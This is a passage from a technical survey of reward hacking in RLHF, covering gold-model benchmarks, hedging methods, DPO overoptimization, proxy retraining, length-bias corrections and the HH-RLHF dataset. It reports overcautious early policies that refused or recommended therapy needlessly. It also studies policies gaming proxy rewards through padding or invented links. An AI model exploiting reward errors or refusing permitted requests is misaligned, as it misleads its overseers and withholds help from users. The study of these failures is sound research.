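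A single gold score per response also rules out some patterns of disagreement. If a third of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A gold model that gives each response one score cannot produce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators among the ways that real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. It also cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which types of annotator produced them. Preferences in a gold-model benchmark are therefore easier for the Bradley–Terry model to represent than people's preferences.

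### Errors learned from data and errors written by formula

Researchers can build a proxy reward model by training it on gold labels or by distorting the gold score with a formula. A trained proxy's errors depend on its data and size. The Harvard researchers used both methods, which makes their study useful for comparing them.

For the formula version, a small open language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers treated a reward model's scores for these summaries as the true scores. The proxy gave most summaries their true score. Above a chosen percentile, the researchers reversed the order, so that better summaries received lower proxy scores. They tried this with the top 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

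This imitates a proxy that is reliable on ordinary responses and fails on exceptional ones. It leaves out any reason for the failure, and the formula dictates much of the outcome. Take the reversal of the top 20%, and suppose that the reversed scores stay within the top fifth of the scale. A summary at true percentile u, for u above 0.8, then gets the proxy percentile 1.8 − u. Averaging over the best-of-n distribution gives

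expected true percentile = 1.8(1 − 0.8ⁿ) − n/(n + 1) + [2n/(n + 1)] × 0.8ⁿ⁺¹

The same paper uses a different formula in a toy example. The proxy reward x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is x¹²(1 − x), rescaled to a maximum of 1. The expected true reward is then n/[C(n + 12)(n + 13)], with C about 0.0294.

| Samples n | Top fifth reversed: true percentile | Toy formula: true reward |
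|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.187 |
| 12 | 0.855 | 0.679 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | 0.801 | 0.033 |

Both true-reward curves peak at 12 samples and then diverge. With the reversal, the highest proxy score belongs to a summary at the 80th percentile, so best-of-n settles there, well above its starting level. With the toy formula, the true reward returns to its starting level at n = 156 and keeps falling towards zero. Both results count as hacking under the Harvard study's definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues require a result worse than the base policy, which only the toy formula produces.

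The depth of a fall in a formula-based benchmark is an assumption rather than a finding. Comparisons between optimization methods also depend on how the benchmark is built. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows, in an exact example with a small set of possible outputs, that moving the scoring defect changes the behavior each method favors.

For the learned version, which the researchers call hacking "in the wild", they trained proxies of 44 million parameters on labels from the AlpacaFarm model. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Because the errors come from a trained network, this version is a better guide to where a real proxy goes wrong. But the AlpacaFarm model, rather than people, supplied all the labels and judged the responses.

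### The hacking threshold and hedging

The Harvard researchers define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence still rise. For best-of-n, it is the n at the peak. To find it, write the expected true reward as an average over proxy percentiles u, where r(u) is the true reward at that percentile, and set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

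∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative when u is below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from responses below that percentile to responses above it. At n = 12, this is the 92nd percentile. The threshold is the point where the true reward gained above the percentile equals the true reward lost below it.

Their remedy, hedging, is to optimize only up to the threshold. One way is to use a smaller n. Another is soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A third, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the proxy reward it achieves.

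The HedgeTune algorithm solves for the best setting. With only the top 5% of summaries reversed, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in expected true reward from about 50 samples onwards. With the learned proxies, soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that follows it. When a proxy was wrong from the start, the best setting was not to optimize.

HedgeTune needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses. The researchers present this as a one-time calibration and suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge. Developers who have only preference data can search over settings instead, though they would still need a trusted way to compare the results. The experiments used the same gold model to find the stopping point and to measure success, which is the most favorable condition for such a method. If the judge used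 for calibration shares the proxy's errors, the calibrated stopping point will come too late.

### The tail of the error

A researcher who writes the error by formula must also decide how common extreme errors are. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally when

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

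Their proof that such errors can defeat a KL penalty rests on a simple construction. Choose a high error level t and a constant c, and raise the probability of errors above t until it equals c/t. Leave everything else in proportion. A share c/t of responses now has an error of at least t, so the average error rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

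When c = 1 and t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of an extreme error to one in a thousand. If the error has a heavy tail, with P(X > x) = x⁻³, the probability starts at one in a billion and the change requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. If the tail is light, with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, reaching the same probability requires 0.99 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls below 0.00003 nats for the heavy tail but stays near 1 nat for the light tail.

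Such a policy differs from the initial one in only one response per thousand, or per million. Its average quality hardly changes, and with heavy tails its KL penalty is close to zero.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow in an ordinary penalized run. They expect trouble when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target, because at a fixed divergence a policy can gain more proxy reward from more extreme errors than from better responses. Bounding the reward removes this problem.

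They also searched for extreme errors in an open 7-billion-parameter reward model, using an algorithm that changes a text token by token to raise its score. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the initial policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is evidence that real reward models have light tails, though a stronger search might find more extreme errors.

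Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the falls seen by Gao and colleagues to errors that depend on quality, in line with the argument in the previous section. In one of their examples, quality is normal with variance 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, which sounds harmless. But a proxy reward of 10 requires either a quality of 10, which is vanishingly rare, or a mediocre response with an error of about 9, which is far more common. As the required score rises, average quality does not rise with it without limit, as it would with independent errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest error.)

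The easiest way to build a synthetic proxy is to add independent normal noise to a gold score, but gold reward then cannot fall as optimization increases. A learned proxy's errors depend on the response, so it can produce the full range of gold-reward curves, including ones that fall.

### The optimizer and the stopping point

Benchmarks usually use best-of-n because it takes little compute and needs no training, but it stays close to the initial policy. With 12,600 samples, the Harvard researchers could reach a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, whereas some policies that Wolf and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning went past 200. KL divergence isn't comparable between the two methods, but a benchmark that stops at a few dozen samples may never reach the peak in true reward. Two reward models can then look equally good even though only one would remain so under further optimization.

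Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate proxy. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

DPO puts this implicit reward into the ordinary loss for preference pairs and trains the policy directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries from the dataset.

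All three methods overoptimized. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Under loose KL constraints, most runs did best after training on a quarter of the data. A benchmark that evaluates only the final checkpoint would miss those peaks and could rank the methods by how badly they overoptimize.

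The decline occurs even though no policy is querying a proxy about unfamiliar responses. The team attributes it to training data that leaves too much undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data holds two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy can therefore split its probability evenly between A and B, or put nearly all of it on C, which appears in no comparison. More generally, according to Raheja and Pochhi, methods that learn from a fixed dataset need data covering the responses of every policy they might reach, while reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses.

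Overoptimization under DPO therefore depends heavily on which responses the dataset contains. Results from a proxy and PPO say little about that.

The DPO experiments are only partly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. People labeled the training data but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between the labelers and the judge. The reinforcement learning law also fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic function of d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't favor either formula.

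### Retraining the proxy

Most benchmarks train one proxy and leave it fixed, so they may overstate how much hacking developers see when they retrain on fresh labels. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain from k rounds of retraining is βd log k, if α and β stay constant and the distances add up. Log k is 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39 for two, three and four rounds, so most of the predicted gain comes in the early rounds.

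Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with the AlpacaFarm gold model. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained a new proxy on those labels. They then ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The researchers varied which labels they trained the proxy on, how they combined old and new proxies, and which policy each round started from.

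Every option that restarted from the initial policy did better than a single round. In the first round, gold reward dropped below zero past about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive. The newest labels alone were enough to prevent this collapse. Pooling the labels from all rounds did better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A mixture of old and new labels the same size as one round's data was only slightly better than the newest labels, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. Averaging the proxies' scores or parameters did no better than using the latest proxy, though combining proxies helped more at 160 million parameters than at 70 million.

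The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. This flattening resembles the predicted logarithm, but the experiment doesn't test the prediction. Pooling gives later proxies more data, which changes α and β, and each round restarts from the initial policy, so the distances don't accumulate across rounds.

Continuing each round from the latest policy was the option closest to the predicted procedure, and it did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The formula can explain this. If every round covers the same distance d₀, the total gold reward after k rounds is k × d₀(α − β log d₀), or k times the result of one round. Iteration therefore helps if each round stops while its gold reward is still positive. If each round continues past the distance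 where that reward falls back to zero, every further round adds another loss. The prediction concerned many short rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran four long ones.

Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the worst runs or match the results of a full restart.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards, not only their averages. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first, though this was only partly visible in the averages.

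In one respect, the simulated labels make retraining look better than it would with human labels. The gold model defines which response is better, so its labels are correct by definition, even for the optimized policy's responses. Human labelers who overrate an authoritative tone would keep overrating it in every round, and each new proxy would learn the same mistake from their labels.

### The choices side by side

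The table shows the direction in which each common setting probably distorts a benchmark, compared with training on human preferences. "Measured" means that an experiment varied the setting and judged the result with a gold model. No entry is based on a comparison with human judgments.

| Choice | Usual setting | Likely distortion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gold model | Many times larger than the proxy | Overstates hacking for developers with large reward models | Measured for proxy size; the comparison with practice is inference |
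| Base model | Gold and proxy from one family or with the same pretraining data | Understates hacking | Inference from errors shared within ensembles |
| Clean labels | The higher gold score always wins | Understates hacking | Measured for random flips only |
| Noisy labels | 25% of labels flipped at random | Understates the harm of human error, above all with large datasets | Inference |
| Form of the gold judgment | One score per response | Understates hacking by excluding cycles and groups that disagree | Inference |
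| Error written by formula | Order reversed among the top scores | Either direction, since the formula sets the depth of the fall | Mathematics |
| Independent normal error | Noise added to the gold score | Understates hacking, since gold reward can't fall | Mathematics; that real errors depend on the response is inference |
| Stopping point | Best-of-n with few samples | Understates hacking | Measured |
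| Number of rounds | One fixed proxy | Overstates hacking for developers who collect fresh labels | Measured for simulated rounds; the comparison with practice is inference |
| Labels in later rounds | The same gold model every time | Overstates the benefit of retraining | Inference |

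## How are length-bias datasets built, and what do they measure?

Length is the usual test case for a known bias because a program can count a response's tokens exactly, without a judge. Length also correlates with preference, with the longer response winning between 56% and 66% of comparisons in the datasets described below. It is also easy to exploit, since a policy can lengthen any answer, even when there is nothing useful to add.

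Researchers can train a reward model on ordinary preference data, where longer responses already win more often. They can also select the training pairs so that longer responses win at a chosen rate. Or they can test a trained reward model on pairs that separate length from quality, either because the better response happens to be shorter or because someone edited a response to change its length.

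### Ordinary preference data

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to general questions | Human labelers | 19,600 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 59.6% |
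| RLCD | Conversation | A model prompted to write one good and one bad response | 40,000 | 63.1% |

These imbalances are mild, but the reward models magnified them. The team sampled eight responses per prompt and computed the correlation between reward and length, which averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

To find out why, they tracked the gap between the two scores for each training pair. The gap stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned little from them. When the gap was large, the models usually favored the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught the models to reward length.

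The team then used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared each bin's average reward before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the non-length reward gain. It made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

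The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few bins contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, the initial responses were already near the length limit, so longer responses could add little reward.

### A reward based on length alone

Next, the researchers replaced the learned reward with

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

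which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm, all of them language models, compared the results with the initial policy's responses on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
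| Longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A formula that ignores the content of a response thus matched the reward models. The simulated annotators' preference for longer responses can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty made responses longer on WebGPT and RLCD but lowered their win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive. If so, some of the reward gain they attribute to length reflects better content, and the share attributed to length is an upper bound on hacking.

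### Which interventions helped

Changes to the reinforcement learning stage gave mixed results. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation cut the average length from 230 to 128 tokens, and the policy still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the policy trained with the same change won only 41%. Penalizing length and leaving long responses out of training each stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

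Changes to the preference data had larger effects. One was to discard pairs until the length differences were symmetric, which removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. It also lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 7 to 9 points, leaving the WebGPT reward model at 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, the balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the standard one, but the policy trained with it beat standard PPO 57% of the time. That policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the initial policy.

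Another intervention added pairs in which the rejected response came from a different prompt. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The resulting policy beat standard PPO on Stack (58% win rate), about matched it on WebGPT (49%) and lost to it on RLCD (44%). No intervention worked on all three datasets.

### Setting the bias by selection

With ordinary data, nobody knows how strongly length should correlate with preference. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) control this correlation by choosing which pairs to train on. They trained a gold reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The longer summary (at least 10% more tokens) won 61% of the time. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share ρ won by the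 longer summary from 20% to 80%.

Every label in these sets still agrees with the gold model, so the bias comes entirely from selection. Its strength follows from a short calculation. Suppose that selection is random apart from which summary won. For any group of pairs that a reward model can't tell apart, the odds that the longer summary wins are then multiplied by

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] / [0.61/0.39]

At ρ = 80%, the factor is 2.6. In the Bradley–Terry model, this amounts to a bonus of 0.94, the logarithm of the factor, for the longer summary. At ρ = 20%, the odds are divided by 6.3, a penalty of 1.83. Even at 50%, there is a penalty of 0.45. The set with 20% is therefore about twice as far from the original data as the set with 80%, although both are equally far from 50%.

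Consistent with this, Fisch and colleagues found it harder to train good policies when shorter summaries won more often. They compared DPO and IPO with distillation, which first trains a reward model and then fits the policy's implicit reward to that model's scores. All methods improved on the initial policy, as scored by the gold model, but distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO when ρ was 50% or less.

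The best method for those sets was usually an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. Building this ensemble requires knowing which feature the benchmark manipulates. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run, which doesn't require that knowledge, brought no gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that ensembles protect against unidentified biases. The gold model also shares its base model with the others, which probably makes hacking look milder.

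### How a correlation of zero can hide a preference

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between reward and length. A pooled correlation uses responses to many prompts together. A within-prompt correlation is computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. The two can disagree completely, as in this example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Response length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
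| Easy question | 50 | 0.3 |
| Easy question | 150 | 0.7 |
| Hard question | 250 | 0.1 |
| Hard question | 350 | 0.5 |

The average length is 200 and the average reward is 0.4. Multiplying each response's deviations from these averages gives 15, −15, −15 and 15, which sum to zero, so the pooled correlation is zero. The rank correlation is also zero. But for each question the longer response scores 0.4 higher, so best-of-n would always choose it. The hard question has longer answers and lower rewards, and this difference between prompts cancels the preference for longer responses within each prompt. Optimization compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is what matters.

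*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a real reward model. Its reward model has two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal representation. One head is meant to capture quality (r_Q) and the other length (r_L). Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- The usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to r_Q + r_L.
- |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), summed over the preferred and rejected responses. This pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards perfect correlation.
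- |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. This pushes the heads to read different directions in the representation.

After training, the researchers discard the length head and optimize the policy against r_Q alone.

On a test set of human-labeled conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 for a standard reward model to 0.01, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the training loss computes its correlations over batches that mix prompts. Splitting the test pairs by length gives a different picture:

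| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |

The last column shows accuracy on length-balanced pairs, where always choosing the longer response would score 50%. This accuracy improved by less than one point. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the quality head gave the longer response the higher score in about 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% = 73% of them, compared with 78% for the standard model. The quality head still favored longer responses more often than people did, even though its overall correlation with length was near zero.

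### Comparing policies at equal length

Language models that judge responses tend to favor long ones, so a policy can win comparisons by writing more. *ODIN* therefore plots quality against length. The researchers trained many policies with different settings for the KL penalty, reward clipping and other parts of the algorithm, and took three checkpoints from each run. GPT-4 scored each checkpoint by comparing its responses with the initial policy's on 300 prompts. The highest scores at each average length form a curve called the Pareto front, and a better reward model should raise the whole curve.

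ODIN's front was above the standard reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up, and the initial policy averaged 220 tokens. A front built from the best of many runs rises with the number of runs, but this favored the standard reward model, which had the larger search. Eight students also compared pairs of policies with similar average lengths and preferred those trained with ODIN, by a wider margin at greater lengths. ODIN produced better policies even though it hardly improved accuracy on balanced pairs.

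Training dozens of policies is expensive, so most researchers correct the win rate of a single policy instead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fit the judge's choices with

P(model wins) = σ(m + φ tanh(Δ/s) + q)

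where m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, φ is the strength of the length effect and q adjusts for the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the middle term removed. For example, with m = q = 0 and φ = 1, a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time, but the controlled figure is 50%.

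The correction removes much of the incentive to be verbose. Asking one version of GPT-4 for detailed rather than concise answers raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

But the regression needs both long and short responses from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If all of a model's responses are much longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δ/s) is always close to 1, so a real advantage (m = 1, φ = 0) fits the data as well as a pure length effect (m = 0, φ = 1). The controlled win rate can also still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's controlled win rate between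 23% and 29%.

### When a longer answer is better

A judge may prefer a longer response because it contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this by changing GPT-4's responses and having GPT-4 judge them against the originals. Repeating a response three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking for a more detailed response raised the win rate. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information, though their evidence comes from one language model's judgments, not people's. They also propose comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length.

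How much length should count also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Their reward model adds a third head to the ODIN design. It reads the prompt and sets a weight g(x), so that the reward is r_Q + g(x) × r_L. They compared it with other reward models on WebGPT:

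| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Data balancing and ODIN mostly moved errors from one group to the other. The two groups' error rates average 42% for the standard model, 41% with balanced data, 42% with ODIN and 39% with the adaptive weight. The grouping is questionable because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, so a pair's group depends on which response the labeler chose as well as on the question.

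They also trained policies and used GPT-4o to compare each with a policy trained on the standard reward model. The policy with the adaptive weight won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied. The ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. Their responses averaged 228, 206 and 125 tokens, respectively, so policies with longer responses ranked higher, and GPT-4o's bias toward longer responses may explain part of the ranking.

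Token counts are exact, but how much length should affect reward depends on human preferences. A reward model with no correlation between reward and length would be wrong about every prompt for which people want detail. The better target is the relationship between length and preference that people show for each kind of prompt, but measuring it requires the human labels that these datasets were meant to replace.

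### Current reward models

One way to limit the ambiguity is to change a response's length without changing its substance. For each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the original correct ones. Padding should not change how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one.

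The table also gives two correlations between reward and length. The pooled correlation comes from RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, and the within-prompt correlation comes from 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, original | Correct solution wins, padded | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
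| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The older model has the classic length bias: it can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but strongly prefers padded ones. The four newer models, whose developers curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, often make the opposite error on these problems, preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The AllenAI model has a clearly positive pooled correlation and a slightly negative within-prompt one, and padding lowers its score by 25 points. The three tests use different prompts and responses, so pooling is not the only reason their results differ. But a developer who looked only at the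 pooled correlation would conclude that this model needs a stronger correction against length, which could make its errors on padded solutions worse. When Fein and colleagues retested an existing length calibration, they likewise found that it removed the pooled correlation but not the within-prompt one.

Their own correction removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that best separates padded from concise solutions. It raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. When they fitted the direction to new responses and applied the method to best-of-64 selection on similar problems, the same model's accuracy barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.3%. Perhaps few of the 64 responses resembled the padded solutions in the test.

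Open-ended questions have no correct answer to hold fixed, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. A language model rewrote responses to 100 Chatbot Arena questions to make them wordier, then rewrote the wordier versions to produce the shorter ones, so that both responses in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across length and four other features, their choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This design doesn't assume that length is irrelevant, but with only 100 length pairs, the human preference rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

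Responses can also grow longer in training that doesn't use a reward model learned from preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that trained policies on written grading criteria. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria. The paper also argues that correcting a reward model for length alone can redirect optimization towards other features that correlate with quality.

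## How are helpful and harmless preference datasets used to test for hacking?

Deciding whether a response is helpful or harmful takes judgment, unlike counting its tokens, which a program can do. Researchers often start from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH or HH-RLHF) because it is public and has human labels. They have built four kinds of test on it, which differ in how much of that human judgment they keep.

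### Two tasks with opposite instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Anthropic team collected the data. Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. About 20 prolific workers produced some 80% of the early data. The team chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote, without checking how accurately they labeled.

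For the helpfulness half, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* response, which the dataset records as rejected. Helpfulness conversations therefore tend to improve as they go on, while harmlessness conversations get worse. The team left "harmful" undefined.

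| Subset | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | Usually the best of 16 samples, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF and updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and researchers and workers each pick it with probability q, independently of one another. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 63% agreement implies a q of about 0.755. Roughly a quarter of the workers' labels would be wrong, so a reward model that always chose the better response would match them only about 75% of the time. The team's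 own reward model matched the workers on 74% of base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampled ones and 67% of online ones. The 74% may be near the ceiling, although a reward model that learns the workers' habits could exceed it. The sample was small, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unusually hard.

### One half of the data against the other

Bai and colleagues split the base and rejection-sampled comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They optimized policies against a reward model trained on one half and scored them with reward models trained on the other. Unlike a gold model, the scoring model does not label the proxy's training data. People labeled both halves, but they did not judge the optimized responses.

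The two reward models' scores for the policy rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other one did. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

This gap can miss a lot of hacking because, as the team warned, both models may fail in the same way. This can happen because they share a base model, which is also a risk with a gold model, or because they learned from the same group of workers' choices. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A policy that learned to invent links could gain reward from both models without widening the gap between their scores.

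The team also had crowdworkers chat with successive snapshots of the final policies and pick the responses they preferred. The policies improved, but by significantly less than the reward model had predicted.

Part of that discrepancy came from a difference between the training and test conversations rather than from hacking. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had started, whereas in the human test the competing models wrote every reply. When the researchers applied the reward model to the workers' actual conversations, its predictions came much closer to the workers' choices. Comparing a proxy's score on one set of prompts with people's verdicts on another can therefore exaggerate hacking.

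### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A second design trains the reward model on one objective and tests it on the other. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data, with 42,000 comparisons in each. Models trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other kind would score about 50%, so the two kinds of label must reward opposite features. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, suggests that these features are detailed answers for helpfulness and refusals for harmlessness. Among the strong reward models it tested, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

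A reward model can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed data, especially if it is large. Raising the weight on harmlessness tenfold lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

The conflict also appears in trained policies. Those trained only on helpfulness comply more readily with harmful requests, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes policies trained on both halves of the data as significantly more harmless. But some early policies trained on both were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

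Bai and colleagues trace this to the way they collected the labels. A bare "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a harmful request. Workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so the data rarely showed good answers later in a conversation, such as an explanation of why the request is harmful.

An outside audit found that the preferred responses were even less useful as examples. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the preferred conversations in the harmlessness half. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse.

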